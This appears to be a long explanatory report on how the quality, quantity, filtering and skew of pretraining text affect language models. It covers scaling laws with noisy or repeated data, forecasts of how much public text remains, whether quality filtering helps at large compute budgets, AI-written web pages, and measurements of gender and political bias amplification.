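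The paper offers two ways to estimate *Q*. The simpler is to subtract the share of corrupted data from 1, so a corpus with 10% corrupted tokens has a *Q* of 0.9. The more general is to set *Q* = *e*^(−Δ), where Δ is a deficiency score that is 0 for perfect data and has no upper limit. The score can combine measures of noise, narrow coverage, repetition and machine-written text. Someone has to choose the weights, so *Q* is partly a matter of judgement. The paper also assumes that merging two independent datasets adds their deficiency scores, so merging two that each have a *Q* of 0.8 would, oddly, give one with a *Q* of 0.64.

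The law rests on the idea of effective sample size. Suppose someone estimates the length of a table by averaging many measurements. If the random error in each measurement has twice the variance, they need twice as many measurements for the same precision, so 1,000 noisy ones are worth 500 better ones. Subramanyam and colleagues assume that text works similarly, so that *D* noisy tokens are worth a smaller number of clean ones. If that number is *D*·*Q*^*k*, putting it into the Chinchilla law in place of *D* gives a data term of

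*B*/(*D*·*Q*^*k*)^β = *B*/(*D*^β *Q*^(β*k*))

Comparing this with the quality-aware law gives γ = β*k*, so *k* = γ/β. Under that law, *D* tokens of quality *Q* are equivalent to *D*·*Q*^(γ/β) clean tokens.

The paper is inconsistent about the effective sample size. Its main text defines it as *D*·*Q*^γ, where γ is what this report calls *k*, but a proof in its appendix has the correct relation. The paper also misprints the Chinchilla formula with negative exponents in the denominators, which would make the loss rise as models and corpora grow.

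To measure γ, the researchers trained small models on two tasks and deliberately damaged some of the training data. One task was English-to-German translation, with 500,000, 1 million or 2 million sentence pairs. The other was next-token prediction on 100 million, 1 billion or 10 billion tokens of C4. They replaced half the tokens in each damaged translation example with padding, and half the tokens in each damaged C4 document with random ones. They damaged 0, 10, 20, 25, 30, 40 or 50% of the examples and ran every combination of dataset size and damage level three times, for a total of 63 runs per task.

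| Task | β | γ | γ/β | Worth of a corpus with *Q* = 0.5, in clean text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token prediction on C4 | 0.396 | 0.401 | 1.01 | 50% of its size |
| Translation | 0.250 | 0.173 | 0.69 | 62% of its size |

Subramanyam and colleagues compare their values of γ with theoretical values of 1 or more, and conclude that models are more robust to noise than theory predicts. But the theoretical values describe effective sample size, so they should be compared with γ/β. For C4, this ratio is almost exactly 1, as the measurement analogy would suggest, and the claim of extra robustness holds only for translation.

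A ratio of 1 also means that the damaged C4 documents contributed almost nothing, although half of their tokens were intact. A corpus with half its documents damaged did about as well as the undamaged half would have done alone. Damaged translation examples still helped somewhat, perhaps because padding removes information without adding anything misleading.

The individual results suggest that noise did more harm in the largest C4 runs than the fitted law predicts. Damaging half the documents raised the loss by about 0.30 at 100 million tokens, 0.13 at 1 billion and 0.09 at 10 billion, while the law gives 0.31, 0.12 and 0.05. Based on a curve through the undamaged runs, the half-damaged corpus of 10 billion tokens gave about the same loss as a clean corpus a third its size. The researchers used a single model size for each task, so they couldn't test whether noise harms larger models less,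 which matters for deciding how much to filter when compute is plentiful.

Random token swaps are also a crude imitation of junk text, and the result doesn't carry over to other kinds of noise. A threat or a false health claim in fluent English contains no swapped tokens, so its corruption rate would be zero.

### Training on the same text again

A developer who is short of good text can train on it more than once. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* by training about 400 models with up to 9 billion parameters. For a model with 8.7 billion parameters trained on 178 billion tokens, the final loss was only 0.5% higher when the tokens came from four passes over 44 billion unique tokens than when they were all unique. Scores on 19 language tasks also showed no significant drop up to about four passes.

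The researchers extended the Chinchilla law by replacing *D* with the number of fresh tokens that would have the same effect:

*D*′ = *U* + *U*·*R\**·(1 − *e*^(−*R*/*R\**))

Here *U* is the number of different tokens and *R* is the number of repeats, so four epochs means *R* = 3. The constant *R\** sets how fast repeated text loses its value, and its fitted value is about 15.

| Epochs | Worth in fresh text, as a multiple of *U* | Average value of a token, compared with fresh text |
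|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 4 | 3.7 | 93% |
| 16 | 10.5 | 66% |
| 40 | 14.9 | 37% |

In the paper's formula, returns diminish from the first repeat, but so slowly that repeated text is almost as useful as fresh text up to about four epochs. People often summarise the paper as showing that returns diminish only after that point. Useful gains continue to about 16 epochs and then fade quickly. However many times a model goes through a text, the benefit never exceeds that of 16 times as much fresh text.

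The formula leaves out the harm that too much repetition can do. In some runs, including ones with 44 epochs, the loss began to rise partway through training. Repeating some of the data far more than the rest may be worse. Muennighoff and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which repeating 0.1% of the training data 100 times significantly degraded the model. Web pages that many sites copy can cause the same kind of imbalance if developers don't remove the duplicates.

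The formula also gives a sense of how much repetition heavy filtering can require. According to Mohri and colleagues, the DCLM-Baseline corpus contains about 3.8 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter, a trillion-parameter model would need 20 trillion. By the formula, matching 20 trillion unique tokens would take about six epochs of DCLM-Baseline.

### How much public text there is

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022), in *Will we run out of data?*, estimated the total amount of public text written by people, and updated their figures in 2024. For the part of the web that search engines index, they combined an estimate of 250 billion pages with averages of 7,000 bytes of text per page and four bytes per token. The updated estimates, before any allowance for quality, are:

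| Source | Median estimate, in trillions of tokens | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 130 | 100–260 |
| Indexed web | 510 | 130–2,100 |
| Whole web, including closed platforms | 3,100 | 1,900–5,200 |

The 240-trillion-token pool that Mohri and colleagues sampled is near the top of the range for Common Crawl, perhaps because nobody had removed duplicates from it.

Villalobos and colleagues then adjusted for noise and repetition. They judged that developers can use 10% to 40% of deduplicated web text without much loss of performance, and that training on the usable part for several epochs is equivalent to having three to five times as much text. A summary of the 2024 update, Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?*, puts the resulting stock at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. That total includes the benefit of repetition, so it corresponds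 to about 60 to 100 trillion different tokens.

Epoch AI, a research institute, expects developers to be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032, with 2028 as the median. If they train on five times as many tokens per parameter as the Chinchilla law recommends, the forecast moves to 2027.

The estimate of when text will run out depends even more on which text counts as usable. The original 2022 paper predicted that good text would run out by 2024. Later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages could match or beat books and scientific papers as training data, which increased the estimated stock of good text fivefold. Evidence that models can train on the same text several times increased the estimate by another factor of two to five.

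The *AI Index Report 2026* still cites the range of years from the 2024 estimate, according to Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*. But published corpora may be growing more slowly than the forecast assumed. Epoch AI reports that language datasets have grown 3.7-fold a year, and lists 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3 in April 2025. At that rate, the largest corpora would have passed 200 trillion tokens by late 2026. Yet in 2026 Microsoft AI used 30 trillion for MAI-Thinking-1 and Reflection AI used 23.8 trillion for Beam. These two may not be typical, since several leading labs don't publish their totals.

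If new text ran out, developers could still make progress for a while by enlarging their models. The Chinchilla law predicts that the loss would fall towards *E* + *B*/*D*^β, with *D* fixed at the size of the stock of text. Epoch AI estimates that this could bring gains equivalent to up to a hundredfold increase in compute before levelling off. Developers could also train on machine-written text or private messages, though using private messages would raise serious privacy and legal problems.

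### Lower loss is not less bias or toxicity

All of these formulas predict loss, and a model trained on skewed text lowers its loss by learning the skew. Suppose that in a corpus "The nurse said that" is followed by "she" nine times in ten and by "he" once. A model that gives the two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average loss of 0.33 on that word, compared with 0.69 for a model that gives each a probability of 0.5. More text from the same source makes the model's estimate of the nine-to-one ratio more precise but does not correct the skew.

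Even a model that reached *E*, the lowest possible loss, would produce insults and stereotypes as often as they appear in its training text. Toxicity can also fall while loss rises, as happened when Welbl and colleagues filtered C4.

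## Whether quality filtering still helps when compute is plentiful

A strict quality filter leaves better text but less of it, and text gradually loses its value when a model trains on it repeatedly. How much a developer should discard therefore depends on how long the model will train. At the compute budgets of most published experiments, strict filtering improves models. Mohri and colleagues conclude that developers should not filter at all at very large budgets, but their conclusion relies on a long extrapolation from small models.

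### What filtering gains at ordinary budgets

DataComp-LM, a 2024 project that compared ways of filtering the same crawl, developed the strict filter behind DCLM-Baseline. Its classifier selects pages that resemble either answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply or OpenHermes-2.5, a set of machine-written examples for training assistants. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, Mizrahi, Larsen and colleagues (2025) trained 7-billion-parameter models on 1.4 trillion tokens with and without this classifier. All the pages had already passed RefinedWeb's simpler rules.

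| Test (accuracy, %) | Without the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 54.6 | 63.1 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 77.8 | 81.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 47.7 | 50.7 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 60.5 | 60.4 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 43.8 | 43.4 |
| Average of ten tests | 63.3 | 64.8 |

The first three tests account for nearly all of the gain. In smaller runs, Mizrahi and colleagues also tested their own filter, which selects pages similar to benchmark questions. Models trained on the filtered data needed 4.7 times less compute to match the accuracy of models trained on the pool without a classifier, and 1.8 times less to match those trained on DCLM-Baseline. The ratio of these figures suggests that the DCLM classifier alone reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 2.6.

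FineWeb-Edu, another 2024 corpus, keeps pages that look educational. *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions* (Fang, Pouransari and colleagues, 2025) cites both corpora as evidence that filtering can greatly improve performance, but notes that each retains only a few trillion tokens.

Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) found in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* that these classifiers do not work by finding web pages similar to the reference set. They trained 350-million-parameter models on smaller and smaller top-ranked portions of a web corpus, using several reference sets for the ranking. Stricter selection usually raised accuracy on school science questions. But for every reference set except one, loss on the reference text fell at first and then rose as selection became stricter. In some cases it ended up higher than for a model trained on the whole corpus.

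The reason is that such a classifier ranks a page by how much more common that sort of text is in the reference set than on the web. Suppose news reports make up 10% of both, while step-by-step explanations make up 2% of the reference set and 0.1% of the web. The ratio is 1 for news and 20 for explanations, so explanations rank higher even though the reference set contains five times as much news. The filter favours text unlike the average web page, and Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that it helps mainly by removing bad text. Their result also means that a filter can raise benchmark scores without making a model better at predicting good text, so studies that judge filters by loss may miss part of the benefit.

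### Looser filters for larger budgets

*Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed, using models that match images to captions, that the best filter changes with the amount of training. It compared training on 128 million image–caption pairs from the web with training on only the 10% whose captions fitted the images best. After 128 million training examples, the model trained on the filtered set was ahead by 7.5% in average accuracy over 18 tasks. Past 450 million examples, the model trained on all the pairs was ahead. By then it had seen each pair three or four times, while the model trained on the filtered set had seen each of its pairs about 35 times.

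Goyal and colleagues describe the declining value of repeated data with a half-life, the number of repeats after which a model learns half as much from an example as it did at first. A good caption is more useful than a mediocre one at first, but once the model has seen it 30 times, it learns more from a new mediocre caption.

Language models rarely train for more than a few epochs, so repetition alone might not matter as much for them. But Mizrahi and colleagues found the same shift in language models that saw each text only once. They ranked the documents in Nemotron-CC with their own filter and kept the best 3%, 10%, 30% or all of the tokens. The share that gave the best benchmark results grew with compute:

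*F* = 4 × 10⁻⁵ · *C*^0.25

The best percentage of tokens to keep rises by a factor of about 1.8 with each tenfold increase in training compute. Of the four percentages tested, 3% was best at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, and 30% would be best at 10²³, according to projections from the fitted curves. RefinedWeb pages showed a similar pattern. The researchers suggest that larger models can learn from messy but varied text that is of little use to small ones.

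Extrapolated, the formula gives a best share of 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a tenth of what the largest training runs use. But the largest run used to fit the formula had only 6 × 10²¹ operations, and Mizrahi and colleagues warn that a different curve might fit better as the share approaches 100%. The formula also assumes that developers enlarge the model along with the data. When the researchers kept the model size fixed and trained for longer, as developers often do, the best share rose much more slowly. A share of 100% also means all of Nemotron-CC, from which other filters had already removed the worst of the web.

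### Training on the raw crawl

Mohri and colleagues trained models with 15 million to 7 billion parameters on unfiltered text, using random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl. For each dataset, they looked for the lowest loss that any combination of model size and training length could reach, regardless of compute. They averaged the loss over C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of machine-written texts.

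On the smallest sample, they compared the raw text with its five filtered versions, three made with a single filter and two with the full RefinedWeb and DCLM-Baseline recipes. The results depended on the size of the model:

- With 15 million parameters, the raw text was still behind four of the five filtered versions after 100 billion tokens, or about 150 epochs, and showed no sign of overtaking them.
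- From 330 million parameters upward, the raw text overtook all five, given enough training.
- The larger the model, the earlier the raw text took the lead. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a 1-billion-parameter model trained on the raw text.

The raw text went from the worst of the six datasets at low compute to the best at high compute. It even beat the version from which Mohri and colleagues had removed only the pages that fail the English test. Those pages contain about 72% of the raw tokens, yet training on them made the models better at predicting English.

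One objection is that the strict filters did worse only because they left too little text. DCLM-Baseline keeps only about 14 million tokens of the sample, which a large model would see hundreds of times in training. Mohri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline, and the raw text still did better. They also ran three benchmarks of everyday reasoning and school science. The scores were much noisier than the losses but followed roughly the same trend, which partly answers the worry that loss undervalues filtering.

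### Why junk costs a large model so little

Mohri and colleagues tested how much junk a model can tolerate by deliberately adding some to the training data. In one version, they invented 10,000 "words" of random letters and combined them into documents. In the other, they took additional web pages and shuffled the words within each page. They added up to eight times as much shuffled text as there was in the original sample.

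The random strings hurt small models, but the damage shrank as models grew. The shuffled pages helped. With 330 million parameters and about 11 billion training tokens, every model trained on added shuffled text did better than the one trained on the original sample alone, except the one with eight times as much. Shuffling "The capital of France is Paris" still leaves "France" and "Paris" near each other, which a large enough model can apparently use.

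In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data* (2025), Ru, Xie and colleagues added random tokens to a corpus of 8 billion tokens and trained models the size of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. Loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when noise made up 5% of the data, and by about 1% when it made up 20%.

Ru and colleagues also warn that noise can lower accuracy on later tasks by 1.5%, but their results support this only weakly. Across four text classification tasks, average accuracy was 71.2% without noise and 71.3% with 20% random noise. It fell to 69.8% only when the noise was drawn from a narrow band of the vocabulary, and that drop disappeared when a slightly more complex classifier used the same model's output.

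These results seem to conflict with those of Subramanyam and colleagues, who found that a corpus with half its documents damaged was worth only half as much. But their damaged documents replaced good ones, while Ru and colleagues and Mohri and colleagues added junk to an intact corpus. Junk seems to do harm mostly by displacing better data. When compute is limited, training on spam pages leaves fewer steps for physics lectures. A developer with enough compute to train on both loses much less.

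Mohri and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation based on a very simple model, which multiplies its input by a matrix to get its prediction. The rank *r* of the matrix is the number of independent patterns the model has room for. If the data contain ρ patterns with strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ σ_ρ, the lowest possible error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + … + σ²_ρ + noise

The best model with room for *r* patterns keeps the *r* strongest, and the rest add to its error. Suppose the data contain two useful patterns with strengths 3 and 1, and a junk pattern with strength 2. A model with room for two keeps the stronger useful pattern and the junk, but loses the weaker useful one. Filtering out the junk would let it keep both useful patterns. A model with room for three keeps everything, so filtering doesn't help it.

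The proof assumes that the model can always tell from the input which kind of text it is reading. In one experiment, the models trained on added shuffled text lost their advantage at the first token of a document, where nothing yet shows whether the words will be in order. Spam is usually recognizable within a line, but a false health article may read just like a true one, and Mohri and colleagues expect wrong statements to do harm if there are enough of them.

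### From 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion

Larger samples required more training before the raw text outperformed the filtered text. A 1-billion-parameter model needed about one epoch on 670 million tokens, three on 2 billion and ten on 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model never did better with raw text on the 10-billion-token sample. To estimate when the entire 240-trillion-token pool would outperform its RefinedWeb version, Mohri and colleagues extrapolated the trend twice, assuming 600 training tokens per parameter in one case and four epochs in the other. Both estimates were about 10³⁰ operations.

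That is about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ operations they cite for the largest training runs, and ten times the forecast they cite for 2030. The two estimates agree on compute but imply very different models. Since training takes about six operations per parameter and token, 600 tokens per parameter means a model of about 17 trillion parameters trained on the whole crawl 42 times, while four epochs means about 170 trillion parameters. The pool is also 24,000 times larger than the largest sample in the experiments. The estimates therefore support the claim that the switch is far away better than they support the specific figure of 10³⁰.

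For current compute budgets, the relevant comparison is between repeating strictly filtered data and training once on a larger, more loosely filtered set. Fang and colleagues found that ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline beat one epoch of the fairly loosely filtered RefinedWeb text it came from, which is ten times larger. This required increasing weight decay, a setting that pulls a model's parameters towards zero and so discourages memorisation. In a 12.6-billion-parameter model trained for ten epochs, doubling the weight decay raised the average score on 22 tasks from 0.489 to 0.523. Training on the same number of tokens without repetition still scored higher, at 0.550.

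Ten epochs of the full DCLM-Baseline would be 38 trillion tokens. According to Held, recent open-weight models train on 15 to 40 trillion. If the result holds at that scale, strict filtering is still the better choice for nearly all of these models. Fang and colleagues expect that to change when compute outgrows data much further, which is the situation Mohri and colleagues study.

Developers can also vary how often each document appears instead of simply keeping or dropping it. Fang and colleagues cut DCLM-Baseline down to 138 billion tokens in several ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each version. The model trained on randomly chosen documents had an average score of 44.4, compared with 46.1 for the model trained on documents that ranked well on both the quality classifier and the number of copies found on the web. Pages that many sites copy tend to be better than average,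 so removing every duplicate also discards a useful signal of quality.

*Youtu-VL 2.0* (November 2026) describes filtering an inherited corpus from 10.5 trillion tokens to 8.4 trillion, a much milder cut than DCLM's. *MobileLLM-R2* (November 2026) describes a pool of over 15 trillion tokens from 194 sources, with a learned weight for each source and a limit of four epochs.

### Faster learning or a better model

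A filter that helps only when compute is limited saves time but does not change what a model can eventually learn. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Advancement or Acceleration*, distinguish acceleration, which is reaching the same performance with less data, from advancement, which is reaching a level that the uncurated data would never allow. They argue that advancement is possible only if the training data differ from the target, meaning the text or task the developer cares about. If the two are the same, the model that best fits the training data is already the best one for the target, and no selection can improve on it.

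They tested this by training models on seven sources, such as web pages, books and code. The table shows how much TANDEM, a method that chooses how heavily to sample each source, improved perplexity (*e* raised to the power of the loss) compared with giving all sources equal weight.

| Target | Gain with 160 million parameters | Gain with 1.1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The same seven sources | 0.05 | 0.11 |
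| The same seven sources, with only 300 million training tokens | 2.58 | 2.29 |
| Common Crawl text, which was left out of training | 8.95 | 5.31 |

In the first setting, one of the other methods led by 3.5 partway through training, but the lead was gone by the end. In the third setting, the gains lasted through the longest runs.

Selecting individual documents produced similar results. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on 5 billion tokens of mathematical web pages. No selection method consistently beat using all the pages when the target was more pages of the same kind, but the best method raised the average score on eight tests from 17.2% to 31.3% when the target was worked answers to mathematics questions.

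The raw crawl differs a good deal from C4 or FineWeb-Edu, so by this argument a filter could have given Mohri and colleagues' models a lasting advantage. It didn't, perhaps because the filters also removed so much usable text, or because a large model learns to tell different kinds of text apart and so closes the gap without a filter. The fall from 8.95 to 5.31 in the last row of the table fits the second explanation, though two model sizes can't show whether the gain would ever reach zero.

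A model that can recognise an abusive forum thread is also better at continuing it, which developers don't want, so this ability is much less reassuring for toxic and skewed text. Mohri and colleagues did not measure toxicity or bias, or test a harm filter separately. They used only dense models, in which every parameter takes part in every prediction. They also did no post-training, so their results cannot show how the models would respond to alignment. A raw crawl is a poor match for the way a polite assistant should write, so removing insults could have a lasting benefit even where removing spam only saves compute. Wang and colleagues' condition allows for that but does not establish it, since their targets were web text and mathematics.

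### AI-written pages

The 240-trillion-token pool ends before 2023, and until then hardly any web text came from language models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl releases between January 2019 and August 2026. They ran two AI detectors on the pages and corrected for the errors each one makes on different kinds of page. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text a language model had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

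The count is of pages, not tokens, and includes pages that a person wrote and an AI system only polished. The share was 27.5% on the sites with the fewest important links pointing to them, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. It was higher for English pages than for other languages, and lower on .gov and .edu sites than on .com sites. A corpus builder who favours well-linked or official sites will therefore collect a smaller share of these pages.

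It is unclear how this text affects a model, a caveat Mohri and colleagues attach to their own conclusion. Ru and colleagues cite experiments from 2024 in which models got steadily worse when each generation trained on the previous one's output, an effect called model collapse. A crawl that is one quarter AI text is a much milder case.

The more recent evidence mostly concerns text that developers deliberately generate with models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports adding 245 billion tokens of web pages about programming and 200 billion tokens of rewritten versions, in styles such as textbook chapters and lecture notes. Most programming scores improved, but the report doesn't separate the effect of the rewrites from that of the original pages. About 1.9 trillion of Nemotron-CC's 6.3 trillion tokens are rephrased text. In Mizrahi and colleagues' tests, a model trained on all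 of Nemotron-CC averaged 64.9%, compared with 63.3% for RefinedWeb pages. The two corpora differ in other ways too, and the researchers could not check the rephrased text for leaked test answers. Datology AI, which sells data curation, says good synthetic text is hard to produce and even harder to make work for larger models.

In these cases a developer chose the source page and the instructions. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) take the same approach in *Generative Data Refinement*, using a model to rewrite data that is too risky to include as it is, such as user posts with private information. No developer makes these choices for the AI text already on the web, where a page may be a careful translation or one of many near-identical product reviews.

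Quality filters may not remove much AI-written text, because it is usually fluent, and they could even increase its share. OpenHermes-2.5, one of the two reference sets for the DCLM classifier, is machine-written, so the classifier may well rank pages higher if they sound like a chatbot. This would rarely have mattered in a 2022 crawl, but it could matter a good deal in one from 2026.

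## How skewed text becomes biased output

A model trained on a corpus that describes most engineers as men tends to describe engineers as men too. People call this bias, but they use the word for three separate things: who is missing from the text, which associations the text contains, and which associations the model produces.

Some groups write little of the text or rarely appear in it. Fewer than 18% of Wikipedia's biographies are about women, according to research cited in *How Far Can Bias Go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024). *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) reports that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in major datasets. Filters cause part of that shortage.

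Associations depend on which words occur together, so a corpus could mention women as often as men and still mention women mostly near hospitals and men mostly near workshops. Thaler and colleagues looked at 220 occupations in Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens, and found only 28 that occurred more often with words for women than with words for men. "Homemaker" had the highest share for women, at 84.8%.

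A model's output depends on those associations, but also on the prompt, the method for choosing each word, and post-training. It can therefore be more or less skewed than the corpus, or skewed in the opposite direction.

### Measuring amplification

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the measure that later studies adapted. For an occupation or activity *o* and a group *g*, the bias score is

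*b*(*o*, *g*) = *c*(*o*, *g*) / Σ *c*(*o*, *g*′)

where *c* counts how often the two occur together and the sum runs over all the groups. Bias amplification is the score in the model's output minus the score in its training data.

In one study, models labelled photographs with an activity and the person doing it. Women were 66% of the people cooking in the training images and 84% in one model's labels for new images, an amplification of 18 percentage points. The average amplification was 5.0 points across all activities and 7.2 points for those in which one gender already had at least a 70% share.

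The subtraction is only fair if the two scores come from comparable material. Zhao and colleagues could assume this, because their new images came from the same collection as the training images. For a language model, a fair comparison needs:

- prompts that resemble the corpus passages on the other side of the subtraction;
- the same rule for deciding which group a passage is about;
- a stated decoding method, since this alone can change the result;
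- the corpus as the baseline, not the real population. If 30% of the engineers in both the corpus and the output are women, the model has amplified nothing, whatever the share among real engineers.

A positive result means different things in different studies. Thaler and colleagues subtract women's share in the corpus from women's share in the output, so a positive figure means more women, not necessarily more bias. Other researchers compare how far each share is from 50%, so a positive figure means the output is less balanced than the corpus. If women's share rises from 30% in the corpus to 45% in the output, the first method gives +15 points and the second gives −15.

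### From word counts to pronouns

Suppose a corpus pairs an occupation with "he" in 70% of cases and "she" in 30%, and nothing else in the sentence indicates the person's gender. Since matching these frequencies gives the lowest loss, the model learns to give "he" a probability of 0.7.

Models learn such skews early. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested more than 780 saved versions of models from different points in their training. They used pairs of sentences such as "Italy is known for being full of lazy people" and the same sentence with "diligent" in place of "lazy", and recorded which one each model assigned the higher probability. In OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, the preference for stereotyped sentences grew fastest in the first 7% of pretraining.

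To connect this preference to the corpus, Yahia and colleagues used pointwise mutual information, log[*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))], which is high when two words occur together more often than by chance. They found no relation between these word associations and the preferences of an untrained model. From about 2,000 training steps onwards, stronger associations in the corpus went with stronger preferences in the model, in both model families they tested.

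Decoding is the procedure that picks a word from the model's probabilities, and its main setting is the temperature, *T*. Decoding raises each probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, a probability of 0.7 for "he" becomes 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 0.84.

| Decoding method | Share of "he" | Amplification (points) |
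|---|---|---|
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 70% | 0 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.7 | 77% | +7 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.5 | 84% | +14 |
| Sampling at temperature 0.2 | 99% | +29 |
| Always taking the likeliest word | 100% | +30 |

Every row uses the same model. Sampling at temperature 1 reproduces the corpus's gender ratio for the occupation, while always choosing the most likely word leaves no women in it.

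Rewarding a system only for correct guesses creates the same effect. If "he" is the correct answer in 70% of cases, a system that always guesses "he" is right 70% of the time, while one that guesses "he" at random in 70% of cases is right only 58% of the time. Zhao and colleagues point out that a classifier trained only for accuracy on two unbalanced labels learns to predict the majority label every time.

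Decoding can have less effect in longer texts, because names, job details and earlier sentences also influence the pronoun. Thaler and colleagues compared four decoding settings, including temperatures of 1 and 0.7. The setting and the choice of prompt together explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share. They did not test the extreme case of always choosing the most likely word.

### Political text and political answers

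The most direct way to test whether a model inherits a skew from its training text is to change only the text. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks* with two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They continued pretraining each model separately on six collections of similar size, which contained left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning text from either news sites or Reddit. A classifier had removed potentially hateful posts, so the collections differed mostly in viewpoint and topic.

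They then scored the models on a 62-statement political questionnaire, whose social scale runs from −10 (liberal) to 10 (conservative). Left-leaning text generally moved the models left and right-leaning text moved them right. Most shifts were small, but the largest took RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. More text and more epochs did not push the models to the ends of the scale.

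The shifts carried over to other tasks. When Feng and colleagues trained the RoBERTa versions to detect hate speech, the version given left-leaning Reddit text scored 89.8 on hate against Black people, compared with 88.0 for the version given right-leaning Reddit text. On hate against white people, the left-leaning version scored lower, at 85.1 compared with 86.9. These gaps are only about two points, but they came from text that had already passed a hate filter.

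This experiment shows that the model inherited bias from the added text, because nothing else differed. It can't show whether the model amplified that bias, because the Reddit posts have no score on the same scale as the model's questionnaire score.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, measured both sides on a common scale. They classified random samples of documents from several open corpora as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral:

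| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning documents per right-leaning one |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pretraining of OLMo 3 | 1.8 |
| RefinedWeb | Pretraining of Falcon 2 | 2.3 |
| The Pile | Pretraining of Pythia | 2.6 |
| OLMo 3 fine-tuning examples | SFT | 6.3 |
| OLMo 3 preference pairs | DPO | 4.5 |

About 5% of the pretraining documents took a political side, compared with about 2.5% of the post-training ones. The classifier missed more left-leaning news articles than right-leaning ones, so the true ratios of left-leaning to right-leaning documents may be higher.

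Ceron and colleagues compared the balance of support and opposition in training documents with the models' answers to 239 statements from European voting guides. The comparison covered eight policy issues, including migration and environmental protection. The average correlation between a dataset and the model trained on it was 0.88. OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as its post-trained versions.

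A correlation this high could mean that a model inherits the positions in its corpus or that it amplifies them. If a model took every position in its corpus twice as strongly, the correlation would still be 1. Each correlation also uses only eight data points, and the pretraining corpora are so similar (an average correlation of 0.96) that a model would probably match another model's corpus nearly as well as its own.

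That similarity suggests that ordinary curation does little to reduce skew. Yahia and colleagues found something similar for stereotypes, using 25 models trained on different data recipes. Keeping only the top 10% of documents by a quality classifier raised one bias score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. On a second benchmark, the same filter raised bias slightly for both corpora. The pattern of biases stayed mostly the same across recipes, so developers shouldn't expect quality filtering to also reduce stereotypes.

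### When a mismatch looks like amplification

An unfair comparison can exaggerate how much an image generator amplifies the bias in its training data. Image generators learn from captioned web images, and several studies, including *Multimodal datasets* (Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe, 2021), had already documented stereotypes in such collections. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) tested whether Stable Diffusion makes these stereotypes worse. For 62 occupations, it compared training images whose captions named the occupation with images generated from prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer".

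The initial estimate that the model amplified gender bias by 12.6 points was inflated by a mismatch between the training captions and the prompts. Nearly 60% of the captions stated the person's gender, while the prompts never did. Caption writers mention gender more often when it is unexpected. For example, captions identified 68% of the female mechanics as women but only 30% of the male ones as men. Mechanics whose captions omit gender therefore include a smaller share of women than mechanics overall, and those captions are the ones that a prompt for "a mechanic" resembles.

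| Basis of comparison | Apparent amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| The training captions themselves as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates amplification a little, because a caption that mentions a woman nearly always produces a picture of one. For captions with no gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. The mismatch explained most of the apparent amplification, but not all of it. The averages from Seshadri and colleagues also exclude occupations whose majority gender changed between the training images and the generated ones.

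The closest equivalent for text is Thaler and colleagues' study of OLMo 7B, an open model pretrained on Dolma. For each of the 220 occupations, they retrieved 100,000 documents and counted words such as "he" and "she" in the sentences that named the occupation. They then gave the model 23 openings for each occupation, such as "On a typical day, the carpenter", and generated 50 continuations of each opening at every decoding setting. The model and two post-trained versions of it produced more than three million responses in total.

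Women's share in the base model's responses averaged 8.5 percentage points lower than in Dolma. Since men were already the majority in most occupations, this counts as amplification under Zhao and colleagues' definition. The drop was largest in farming, fishing and forestry (15.7 points) and in installation and repair (14.1 points). Cleaning was the only sector in which women's share rose.

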